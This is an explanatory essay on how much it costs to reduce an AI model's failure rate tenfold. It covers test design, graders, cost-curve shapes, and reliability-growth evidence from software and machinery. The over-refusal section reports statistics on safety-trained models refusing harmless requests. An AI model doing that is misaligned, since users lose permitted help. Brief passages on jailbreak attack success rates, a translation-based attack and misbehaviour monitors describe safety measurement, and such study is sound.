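# What it costs to cut an AI model's failure rate by each further factor of ten

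## What a failure rate is and what counts as its cost

The failure rate of an AI model is the share of cases, drawn from a stated set, in which the model does something its developer does not want. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a failure can be presenting a falsehood as fact or explaining how to build a weapon. Developers can make such failures rarer, at a cost in data, computing, staff time and lost usefulness.

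A hospital might try out a model only if it fails on no more than 1 request in 1,000, and let it work unsupervised only at 1 in 10,000. A model that fails on 1 in 100 would need its failure rate cut by a factor of ten to meet the first standard, and by another factor of ten to meet the second. The second cut might cost the same as the first, or many times more, or be impossible at any price because the method has stopped working. Over a million requests, the first cut prevents 9,000 failures and the second prevents another 900. So even if both cuts cost the same, each failure prevented by the second costs ten times as much.

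### One model, several failure rates

A failure rate needs a set of cases to test on, a definition of failure, and a grader, meaning the person or program that decides whether an answer meets the definition. An invented example shows how much hangs on the cases alone. Suppose a developer tests one chatbot for answers that would help somebody commit a crime:

| Cases | Number tested | Failures | Failure rate |
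|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations, picked at random | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Plainly harmful requests, asked outright | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| The same harmful requests, disguised by skilled attackers | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

For the same model, a company can correctly quote the lowest failure rate, 0.01%, and a critic the highest, 30%, which is 3,000 times as high. Ordinary conversations seldom touch on crime, so the 0.01% mostly reflects how rarely the chatbot is in a situation where it could fail.

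Real models show gaps of this kind too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that family of models, estimates that disallowed sexual content from the flagship model, Sol, would appear in about 0.07% of ordinary ChatGPT turns (a turn is one message and its answer). On a set of difficult prompts, the rate is 5.2%, about 74 times as high. OpenAI built that set around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates on it do not represent average traffic.

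*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method behind the estimate for ordinary traffic. The method takes real conversations that users had with an older model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next answer, and another model grades it. The paper compares this simulation with the difficult prompts as a way to predict whether a given type of disallowed content would become more or less common with the next model. Among the cases where the real rate changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13, which is about as good as guessing. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that money spent on lowering the failure rate on a hard test set may do little to lower it in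 everyday use.

Failure is hard to define. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. Someone planning a holiday show or a bomb could ask the same question. The failure rate is higher if the developer counts every answer to this question as a failure than if it counts only detailed instructions.

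A measured failure rate also depends on the grader. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages models have seen little of, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They tried 50 requests on each of three models. A keyword grader, which counts an attack as successful whenever the answer contains no stock phrase of refusal, scored 144 of the 150 attempts as successes, or 96.0%. A language model instructed to check whether the answer was specific and convincing scored 4 as successes, or 2.7%. When the researchers read one model's 50 answers, they found that 31 were just the request translated back into English. A developer who switched from the keyword grader to the stricter one would see the failure rate drop by more than a factor of ten without changing the model.

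Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the grader actually measures that quantity. Their analogy for an invalid comparison is a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new drug against three-year survival under the old one. A precisely defined measure can also be invalid. If a failure were defined as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", one could measure the failure rate perfectly and learn nothing about safety. The cost of a factor of ten can therefore be measured only if the cases, the definition of failure and the grader all stay fixed while the spending changes.

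The model's settings must also be held fixed, which is harder than it sounds. Many models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. OpenAI tests safety at the lowest level because the vast majority of use happens there, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. For *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio put the same biology questions to models from ten developers over about a month. Most scores stayed flat, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions rose from about 37% to 57%.

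### Jailbreaks, hallucinations and harmful answers

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked requests, that get the forbidden result within a stated attack budget. The rate means little without this budget, which limits the attacker's attempts, computing or working hours. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance per attempt. For this attack, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance. Some developers instead report the share of attacks that a model withstands.

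A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. One way to count hallucinations is by response, where any factual error makes the whole response a failure, so a long answer with one wrong date counts the same as an invented biography. OpenAI counts this way for GPT-5.6, on conversations in which users had reported errors. Short factual questions allow a finer count. On one such test, SimpleQA, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 answered 46% of the questions correctly, hallucinated on 49% and left 5% unanswered. A developer can therefore lower the hallucination rate by giving the model more knowledge or by getting it to say "I don't know" more often, and these have quite different costs.

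A model can give a harmful answer to an ordinary request, with no attacker involved. For example, somebody asks for an insult or for advice on a crisis, and the model's reply breaks the developer's rules. These failures are naturally counted per conversation turn. OpenAI forecast that 8.6 in every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. Other kinds of failure are far rarer or far more common, so each kind needs its own rate. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tracks categories of failure whose rates span four factors of ten.

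None of these counts measures how bad a failure is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average success rates count a harmless formatting error the same as deleting files. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine on average.

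### What developers do, and what they pay

A language model first learns from a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples of wanted behaviour, such as harmful requests paired with good refusals. Adversarial training fine-tunes the model on attacks that have just worked against it, and repeats this as new attacks turn up. A classifier is a separate model, or a small added component, that reads the exchange and blocks it if it looks harmful. A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before it answers, during which it can apply the developer's rules or notice a mistake.

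These methods draw on five kinds of resource:

- Training examples, which people or other models have to write, collect and label.
- Training computing, the chip time for learning from those examples and for finding the attacks to train on. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on an automated search for jailbreaks, which would have kept a single chip busy for about 80 years.
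- Expert hours. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on conversations with people in distress, and cut undesired responses by 65–80%. That is a factor of three to five, so well short of ten.
- Answer-time computing, the chip time that goes into each answer through longer reasoning, repeated attempts or a classifier that reads along.
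- Usefulness, which users lose when a model refuses harmless requests or abstains from questions it could have answered correctly.

Some of these costs are paid once and others on every query, and that difference can decide which method is cheaper. Suppose that $1 million of extra training and a classifier costing a hundredth of a cent per query lower the failure rate equally. The classifier costs $100,000 over a billion queries, which is less than the training, but $10 million over 100 billion. The two cost the same at 10 billion queries, so the price of cutting the failure rate tenfold means little unless we know how much people will use the model.

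OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a monitor for misbehaviour on all external use of its later model GPT-6 Astra in which the model operates tools, "with significant compute cost". The monitor uses more compute with each such query. Work that looks as if it need only be done once can also need repeating. OpenAI planned to keep its automated search for jailbreaks running for as long as GPT-5.6 was in use, with new fixes and tests for whatever it found.

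### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program but resembles a question about killing a snake. When a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests more often, it tends to refuse such lookalikes more often too. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models that learn from correct labels may also over-refuse, so mislabelled training data can't be the whole explanation.

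The over-refusal rate is also a failure rate, with its own cases and grader. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses two public collections of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts. A grader sorts each response into direct answer, direct refusal or indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of responses in the two refusal groups. The rate depends on the choice of prompts. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), safety fine-tuning raised outright refusals from 26.2% to 39.9% on a collection of especially difficult harmless prompts, and from 2.9% to 12.2% on another.

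Refusing harmless requests is a cost that never appears on the developer's bill, and a test made up only of harmful requests can't measure it. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on such a test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents a safety index that avoids this problem by combining the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered. Developers sometimes accept this cost knowingly. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that it chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, and that its classifiers would therefore continue to block some harmless uses.

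The tradeoff between safety and usefulness can improve, though. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. These are two different models, so the comparison doesn't show how many more harmless requests a single model would refuse if it were trained more strictly.

### Nines and logarithmic axes

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three, so each added nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. The convention comes from fields where the unit is time. *Lies, damn lies, and statistics*, from the software company QNX, puts yearly downtime at 3.65 days for a system available 99% of the time, 8.76 hours at 99.9%, and about five minutes at 99.999%. Aviation has a much stricter standard. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US target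 of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is nine nines per hour of flight.

Rates like these are hard to read on an ordinary chart. If the axis runs from 0 to 1%, the drop from 1% to 0.1% takes up nine tenths of it, and every later improvement fits into the last tenth. A logarithmic axis gives each factor of ten the same length, so the drop from 0.1% to 0.01% is as easy to see as the one before. But it can't show zero, the rate when a test finds no failures. Williams and colleagues therefore add half a failure to the count and one case to the total. No failures in 100,000 cases then becomes a rate of about 0.0005%, a number that depends entirely on the size of the test.

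The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in VentureBeat, says that "Every single nine is the same amount of work," where a nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. That would be an exponential curve, on which each nine adds the same amount to the total work. On the blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly considers a worse possibility, that each nine takes more resources than all the earlier ones together. This can happen on a power-law curve, where each nine multiplies the total. Both are rules of thumb. Kelly says nines take so many resources because doing more of the same does not reach the next one, and people have to find a new way of working. If that holds for AI models, any single method has a floor, a failure rate that it cannot get below even with more resources.

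## Three shapes a cost curve can take

Whether a developer can afford to cut a model's failure rate by another factor of ten depends on the shape of the cost curve. The curve gives the failure rate r that one method reaches after using a total of C dollars, chip hours or training examples. Most rules of thumb about reliability assume one of three shapes.

On an exponential curve, the failure rate r falls with spending C as r = A·exp(−kC), where A is the failure rate before any spending and k sets how fast it falls. Each extra unit of spending removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, so cutting r to a tenth takes another ln(10)/k of spending, or about 2.3/k, whatever the starting point. If each million dollars removes 21% of the remaining failures, every factor of ten costs about $10 million. Having a model answer several times and taking a majority vote can produce this shape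 under the right conditions.

On a power-law curve, the failure rate r falls with total cost C as r = a·C^(−b), where a is the failure rate at C = 1 and b is the exponent. Each doubling of C removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, so cutting r to a tenth multiplies C by 10^(1/b), which is 10 if b = 1 and 100 if b = 0.5. With b = 0.5, a developer who has spent $1 million needs a total of $100 million for the next factor of ten and $10 billion for the one after that. Power laws tend to appear when failures come from many separate causes, some much rarer than others.

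A curve with a floor adds a constant, f, giving r = f + a·C^(−b). Spending shrinks only the second term, so the failure rate stays above f however much is spent. A floor can come from the test rather than the model. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that scores can level off below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. If the key is wrong on 0.5% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly still has a measured failure rate of 0.5%.

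People sometimes call the cost of a perfectly safe model unbounded. That is true of all three curves, since no finite C brings r to zero, but it has very different consequences. Solving each formula for C gives the price of a target:

- Exponential: C = ln(A/r)/k. The total grows without limit as the target approaches zero, but slowly, and the price of a nine stays the same.
- Power law: C = (a/r)^(1/b). Every target above zero has a finite price, but the price of a nine itself grows without limit.
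- Floor: C = (a/(r − f))^(1/b). The price becomes infinite at r = f, while the failure rate is still above zero.

Learning theory gives some reason to expect exponentials and power laws. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) studied programs that learn from labelled examples to sort cases into two classes. The number of examples, n, stands in for cost. They assumed that some available rule gets the error as close to zero as one likes, which excludes a floor. They proved that, apart from trivial problems, the best achievable error falls exponentially, as the power law 1/n, or so slowly in the worst case that no rate can be guaranteed.

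The exponential case arises, for example, when the program only has to choose from a finite list of rules. A rule that errs on a share ε of cases makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks by the same factor with each added example. The 1/n case, a power law with b = 1, arises when the program has to find a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as the temperature above which a machine breaks down. The examples closest to the cut-off narrow it down, but getting ten times closer takes about ten times as many examples. The possible rates also depend on how the program learns. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found a fourth rate, log(n)/n, for the standard method of picking a rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples.

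It's unclear how far this carries over to AI safety. The theorems assume that training and test cases come from the same unchanging source, but people who write jailbreaks change their inputs in response to the defence. The theorems also assume that the failure rate has no floor, and the floor is often what a developer most wants to know about.

### Two measurements fit all three curves

Suppose a developer measures a failure rate of 10% at a cost of 1 and 1% at a cost of 10. An exponential curve with k ≈ 0.256 passes through both points. So does a power law with b = 1, and so does a curve with a floor of 0.5% and b ≈ 1.28. The total cost of reaching lower rates is then:

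| Target failure rate | Exponential | Power law | Floor of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 19 | 100 | never |
| 0.01% | 28 | 1,000 | never |

For the hospital that allows unsupervised use only at 1 failure in 10,000, the cost is 28 or 1,000, or this method can't reach the target. All three forecasts fit the developer's two measurements exactly, so those measurements can't be used to choose between them. If there is a floor, the measurements don't determine its value either, because for any floor below 1% some curve of this kind passes through both points.

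A third measurement between the two helps a little. At a cost of 3, the exponential predicts a failure rate of 6.0%, the power law 3.3% and the curve with a floor 2.8%. On a test of 1,000 cases, that is 60, 33 or 28 failures. The test could probably distinguish the exponential from the other two curves. But chance often moves a count of about 30 by five or six, so the test couldn't show whether there is a floor.

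Measuring at a higher cost distinguishes the two curves much better. At a cost of 100, the power law predicts a failure rate of 0.1% and the curve with a floor predicts 0.53%, or 10 failures against 53 in a test of 10,000 cases. But the developer has to spend ten times as much as before to find out whether the spending was worthwhile.

### Why a floor is hard to see in advance

On a chart with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, and a floor makes the line bend. The bend is hard to detect until the failure rate is close to the floor. The steepness of the curve at any point is b·(1 − f/r), where b is the steepness without a floor, f is the floor and r is the current failure rate. If a method with a floor of 0.01% has cut the rate from 10% to 1%, the steepness has changed from 0.999b to 0.99b, which no realistic measurement would pick up. The steepness doesn't fall to half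 of b until the rate reaches 0.02%, twice the floor.

An experiment with a known floor shows the same thing. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of machine learning in high-energy physics, set up a toy problem in which one small neural network, the teacher, produces answers and other networks, the students, learn to imitate them. The researchers added random noise to the teacher's answers. No student can predict noise, so they knew exactly where the floor was: at a loss of 0.01. (Loss measures how far a model's answers are from the right ones. It isn't a failure rate, but the formula with a floor is the same.)

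As computing grew, the loss first fell steeply, then followed a power law with no visible bend, and curved only when it was very close to the floor. A fit that included this last stretch put the floor at 0.0101, almost exactly right. Before that stretch, in the paper's words, "nothing signals where the power law ends." A formula fitted to all the combinations of model size and training data at once put the floor at 0.011, about 10% too high.

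The same researchers then studied a real task, identifying the kind of particle that produced a spray of debris in a collider. They had about 11 billion simulated sprays, and the loss was still falling along a power law, too far from any floor for them to estimate one. They also found that a floor can come from a correctable choice. When the task used compressed data, keeping more of the original information lowered the loss the models could reach. And when they set the learning rate (the size of the steps in which a network adjusts itself) once and didn't retune it for larger runs, the fit gave a floor higher than the best loss they had already measured.

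Language models present the same difficulty. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) made several independent fits, each based on 128 training runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The fits agreed well near the data but gave very different floors. Assumptions about the floor can also change which method looks better. The researchers compared two ways of arranging a model's layers, and one did better at every size they tested. The fits predicted that the other design would eventually overtake it if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one. A developer choosing between two safety methods from small experiments could face the same ambiguity.

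Curve fitting can also produce a floor where none exists. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, simulated error curves whose true floor was zero and fitted the usual formula with a floor to them. Depending on the shape of the curve, the fit attributed from 1% to 98% of the error to a floor. In 117 published curves of AI error against resources such as computing or model size, the median share attributed to a floor was 96%, but the simulation also produced that figure without a floor. Some of the published curves may well have real floors, but the fits are poor evidence of them.

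Ignatov points out that medical statisticians know this problem well. If some patients in a cancer trial are cured and the rest will eventually relapse, a patient who hasn't relapsed by the end of the trial could belong to either group. Statisticians therefore can't tell from the data how many patients are cured without making further assumptions.

Leaving the floor out of the formula distorts the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six language models from the Pythia family with and without a floor, and the exponents differed by nearly a factor of two. For a failure rate, halving the exponent b from 1 to 0.5 means that the next factor of ten costs 100 times as much instead of 10 times. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows with simulated runs that, even with a known floor, the forecast becomes less certain the further it reaches beyond the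 data. Having to estimate the floor adds to the uncertainty.

A fitted floor above the target or a straight line so far is therefore weak evidence for deciding whether to give up on a method or expect it to reach the target.

### Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same work

Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. He made the equal-work claim in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, to explain why self-driving has taken so long. He estimated that in about five years Tesla "went through maybe three nines or two nines", adding that he didn't know the exact number.

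Some retellings keep the claim intact, such as an article from the publisher O'Reilly that says each nine takes about as much work as the last. *The March of Nines* (Zabihi, 2025) instead says each nine takes "as much work as all the previous ones combined", then quotes Karpathy's actual words a few paragraphs later. Kevin Kelly's essay on The Technium presents the equal-work rule as workplace folklore, along with a harsher version in which each nine takes ten times as much work as the one before. But its forecast for the self-driving company Waymo is that the remaining nines will cost as much again as everything spent so far, about $25 billion.

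These are different curves. If the first nine costs 1, the total cost grows as follows:

| Nines reached | Each costs the same | Each costs as much as all earlier ones together | Each costs ten times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 111 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1,111 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 | 11,111 |
| 9 | 9 | 256 | 111,111,111 |

If each nine costs as much as all the earlier ones together, the total cost doubles with each nine, which gives a power law with b ≈ 3.3, since 10^(1/3.3) is about 2. If each nine costs ten times the last, the curve soon approaches a power law with b = 1. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's book on keeping online services running, says an improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous one. If that held for every nine, b would be about 0.5.

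The misreading matters for forecasts. If Waymo's $25 billion had bought five nines, a sixth would cost $5 billion under Karpathy's rule and $25 billion under the doubling rule. Yet someone who has worked through only two or three nines has very little evidence to tell the rules apart. Both give the same total cost for the first two nines, and for the first three the totals are 3 and 4 times the cost of the first nine.

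Karpathy's experience is evidence against the steepest curves, at least if "work" means time. Suppose Tesla gained two nines in five years. If the second took ten times as long as the first, the first took about five and a half months and the second about four and a half years, a difference the head of the project would surely have noticed. If the second took only twice as long, they took 20 and 40 months. Karpathy could easily have remembered those as roughly equal, since even the number of nines is uncertain in his recollection.

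But he never defined "work", and time and money can give different curves. Suppose each nine takes two years while the company doubles its spending every year. The time per nine is constant, but each nine costs four times as much as the one before, which is a power law with b ≈ 1.7. A developer who used his rule to budget in dollars would then badly underestimate the cost of later nines.

The claim might hold for a company but not for any single method, such as training on more examples of good refusals. Over five years a company can replace its sensors, software and training methods, as Kelly thinks it must, so an engineer could see steady progress even though each method reached its own floor. Karpathy also mentioned "pockets of behavior that need patching". If later pockets are rarer and so take longer to find, one would expect a power law.

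*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, assumes without testing it that each added nine of reliability takes roughly equal engineering effort. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 36.6% of the time, so a human has to check long tasks at intervals. The paper argues that lengthening those intervals is expensive, but I think its own assumption implies the opposite. By its formula, a 90% chance of no errors between checks requires a check every 10 steps at 99% reliability and every 105 steps at 99.9%. If every nine takes the same effort, each equal amount of effort makes the interval about ten times longer.

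Testing Karpathy's claim would take a record of one system over at least four nines, with the test cases, the definition of failure and the grader held fixed. The developer would log engineer hours, computing and money separately each time the failure rate fell by another factor of ten. If the claim is true for hours, a chart with the failure rate on a logarithmic vertical axis and hours on an ordinary horizontal axis would show a straight line. If the line kept flattening, so that each nine took clearly more hours than the last, the claim would be false for hours. The same test would apply to computing and money.

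## Why rare failures take longer to find

A developer who corrects failures as testing reveals them tends to correct the common ones first. The remaining failures take longer to find, and correcting each one lowers the failure rate by less. This is the usual argument that each further tenfold reduction should take more work than the last. Software engineers made the argument precise in the 1990s, and most of the relevant measurements come from ordinary software and machinery.

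The argument treats the failure rate as a sum over failure modes, where a failure mode is one distinct kind of input or situation that makes the system fail. It has four premises:

1. The system has N failure modes. Mode i occurs in a share λi of all cases, and no case belongs to two modes.
2. The tests are a random sample of the cases the system meets in use, and the mix of cases doesn't change.
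3. The tester notices a mode the first time it occurs and removes it completely.
4. Removing one mode leaves the others as they were.

A mode that occurs in a share λ of cases has a chance of (1 − λ)^t, or very nearly exp(−λt), of not showing up in t tests. If it hasn't shown up, it still adds λ to the failure rate. The expected failure rate after t tests is therefore

r(t) = Σ λi·exp(−λi·t)

If all the modes are equally common, the failure rate falls exponentially with testing, and each factor of ten takes the same number of further tests, 2.3/λ. So when each factor of ten takes more tests than the last, it is because some modes are rarer than others.

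A chatbot might have three failure modes, which occur in 1 of 100, 1 of 10,000 and 1 of 1,000,000 cases, so its failure rate starts at about 1%. After 1,000 tests, the first mode has almost certainly been found and removed, and the expected rate is about 0.009%. To reduce the rate to a hundredth of that, the second mode must be removed too, which takes about 100,000 tests.

### The worst case

Even without knowing the λi in advance, a developer can calculate an upper limit on the expected failure rate after testing, as *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) shows. After t tests, a very common mode is almost certainly gone, and a very rare one adds almost nothing to the failure rate, so the worst mode is somewhere in between. A mode's expected contribution is λ·exp(−λt). Its derivative, (1 − λt)·exp(−λt), is zero at λ = 1/t, where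 the contribution reaches its maximum of 1/(e·t). N modes therefore leave an expected failure rate of at most N/(e·t).

With 1,000 modes and a million tests, the bound is about 0.037%. In the worst case, each mode occurs once in a million cases, and the tests miss about 368 of the modes by chance.

Running ten times as many tests cuts the bound to a tenth, so the bound is a power law with b = 1. But no fixed set of failure modes keeps matching the bound as the number of tests grows. For example, modes that each occur once in a million cases are the worst case after a million tests, but nearly all of them are gone after ten million.

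Using the bound also requires a value for N, which software engineers can estimate from the length of the program. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, calls one fault per 4,000 lines of code good and cites a project with one per 25,000. At the first rate, a program of 100,000 lines would have 25 faults. A language model's behaviour comes from its trained parameters, so its developer can't estimate N by counting lines of code. The developer can therefore learn more from the bound about how quickly the failure rate falls than about how high it is.

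### How a spread of rates produces a power law

Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, looked at what happens in a large system whose failure modes differ enormously in frequency. Suppose there are 100 modes that occur between once in 100 and once in 1,000 cases, another 100 between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000, and so on down. The number of modes near any rate λ is then proportional to k/λ, with k = 100/ln(10), or about 43. The sum becomes an integral:

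r(t) ≈ ∫ λ·(k/λ)·exp(−λt) dλ = k/t

If the 1,000 modes of the earlier example are spread this way over ten factors of ten, a million tests leave a failure rate of about 0.0043%, which is about an eighth of the worst case. Ten million tests leave about 0.00043%, so cutting the rate by another factor of ten still takes ten times as many tests.

The number of corrections grows much more slowly than the cost of testing. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate requires finding and removing about 100 more failure modes, whatever the current rate. So Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same work could be true of the hours engineers spend on corrections, while the cost of testing grows tenfold with each nine.

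If rare modes outnumber common ones, cutting the failure rate takes even more tests. When each tenfold step down in frequency holds about 3.2 times as many modes as the step before, the failure rate falls only as the square root of the number of tests, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many. If the number of modes is limited, the system eventually runs out of them, and once there have been enough tests to find even the rarest, the failure rate falls exponentially again. As long as the four premises hold, the failure rate has no lower limit above zero.

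### Measurements from software

The best-known data on rare faults come from Edward Adams, who analysed the design errors that customers reported in IBM's software from 1975 to 1980. According to Ladkin, a third of the reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. A manufacturer can learn of such faults only because many customers run the same program. On 5,000 machines, such a fault causes a failure about once a year.

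Ladkin infers that testing can find only the faults behind two thirds of all failures. This doesn't follow, because if a third of the faults each cause failures so rarely, together they cause far less than a third of all failures. Brady and colleagues read Adams's figures as covering several factors of ten in frequency. Among the more common faults, the rarer ones are more numerous, to the extent that cutting the failure rate by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many tests. The rarest faults are spread evenly across the factors of ten in frequency, so the same cut takes only ten times as many.

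Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use an experiment that followed six programs as programmers removed bugs one at a time. One program's failure probability per input went from 98% after the first bug was removed to 10.7%, 0.26%, 0.21%, 0.12% and 0.077%. These rates fall roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with each removal cutting the rate about fourfold, so a tenfold cut takes between one and two removals. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* assumes the same pattern, which had appeared in older projects at Siemens.

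Butler and Finelli extended the line for the same program to the reliability that a flight-control system needs, a failure chance of one in a billion over ten hours. Reaching it would require fixing only 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program in real time. The measurements cover about three factors of ten and the extrapolation covers another eleven, so the 340,000-year figure illustrates the mathematics but is a poor prediction for any real program.

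Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a military-style command and control system, estimated with a statistical model. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew 11.7-fold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the average time to the next failure grew 3.65-fold, from 289 to 1,054 units. These figures fit a power law in which the average time to the next failure grows as total test time raised to the power b, with b about 0.53. If that pattern continued, a tenfold increase in the average time to the next failure would take about 80 times as much total testing, but the data cover only a 3.65-fold increase.

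### Duane's straight lines

Machines show a similar pattern. In 1964 J. T. Duane of General Electric published failure records for five types of equipment under development, including aircraft generators and a jet engine. Engineers tested each one, modified it after failures and tested it again. Duane divided the total failures so far by the total hours of testing so far, and plotted this rate against the total hours. On logarithmic axes, the points fell near a straight line. According to the US standards agency NIST, many other engineers have seen similar lines since.

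The slope of the line is the exponent b. *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, an engineering handbook, says b is generally between 0.35 and 0.5, and associates 0.6 with a vigorous programme with active support from management. A small increase in the slope can reduce testing time considerably. In one of the manual's examples, a slope of 0.41 instead of 0.4 shortens the testing from 9,000 hours to 7,600.

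| Case | Exponent b | Total testing for the next factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes spread evenly (theory) | 1 | 10 times as much |
| Duane line, vigorous programme | 0.6 | 46 times |
| Command and control software | 0.53 | 80 times |
| Duane line, upper end of the usual range | 0.5 | 100 times |
| Duane line, lower end of the usual range | 0.35 | 720 times |

These slopes are all shallower than an even spread of failure modes would give. Rare modes might outnumber common ones, repairs might not always work, or there might be a floor below which the failure rate doesn't fall. Jones argues for a floor in *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, after examining 14 sets of failure times, most of them from US military handbooks. The failure rate rose in four sets and fell in the other ten, where it ended on average at 17% of its starting value. When Jones subtracted the final rate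 from each of those ten, the remainder fell roughly as 1/t in nine of them, the fastest decline this way of counting allows. A Duane line with a slope of about 0.5 could therefore be a steep decline on top of a constant rate.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Jones measures the starting rate from very few failures, and from only one in the longest data set. Measured this way, a system that never improved would appear to improve about 63% of the time, or in about nine of the 14 sets. Still, the rate fell to less than a tenth of its starting value in five sets, and chance alone would produce a drop that large in about one. Early estimates of the floor are also unreliable. From the first five failures in the longest set, Jones estimated a floor of 0.197 failures per unit of time, but the rate later fell to 0.135.

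### Miles driven by self-driving cars

Self-driving cars look like a good modern test, since some companies publish both miles and crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of 7.1 million miles in which Waymo's driverless cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than a human benchmark. Waymo put the reduction at 82% after 170 million miles, and the trade site EVwire reports the same figure after 220 million. The crash rate went from 20% of the human rate to 18% with 31 times as many miles, whereas it would have fallen by a factor of about 31 if those miles had worked like tests in the model.

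Waymo's crash data are weak evidence of what it costs to cut a failure rate by a factor of ten. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and better software can't prevent every collision that another driver causes. The company has also expanded its service, which has changed the mix of roads, and miles with passengers don't measure how much it spent on safety.

Records of disengagements, when a human or the car itself ends automated driving during a test, show a decline as miles accumulate. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the disengagement rate is not an indicator of safety, partly because human supervisors sometimes step in needlessly or fail to step in when they should.

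### One correction can remove many failure modes

A programmer can often fix a fault by changing the few lines that cause it. Fine-tuning a language model, by contrast, changes parameters that it also uses for other inputs, so training on one failure may also prevent many others that nobody has seen. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate should therefore take less work, and the mathematical model can be used to calculate how much less.

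If each correction removes 10% of the remaining failure rate, 22 corrections cut the rate by a factor of ten, however low it already is, so the rate falls exponentially with the number of corrections. But each correction requires a new failure, and when failures are a tenth as common, finding one takes ten times as many tests. If each correction removes a share q of the failure rate, the rate after a large number of tests t is about (1 − q)/(q·t), here 9/t. A million tests would leave a failure rate of about 0.0009%, compared with 0.037% in the worst case for 1,000 separate failure modes. Every target takes far fewer tests to reach than in that worst case, but the next factor of ten still takes ten times as many tests.

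To change that, the developer has to find failures faster than ordinary use produces them. Brady and colleagues calculate that if a program divides cleanly into K equal parts, t tests aimed at one part do as much for it as K·t tests spread over the whole. If one targeted test in 100 found a failure no matter how rare failures had become, 22 corrections would always take 2,200 tests, and the failure rate would fall exponentially with the number of tests as well as with the number of corrections. Adversarial training relies on this kind of targeted search. But each time failures become ten times rarer in ordinary use, the search has to beat random testing by another factor of ten to keep finding them at the same rate.

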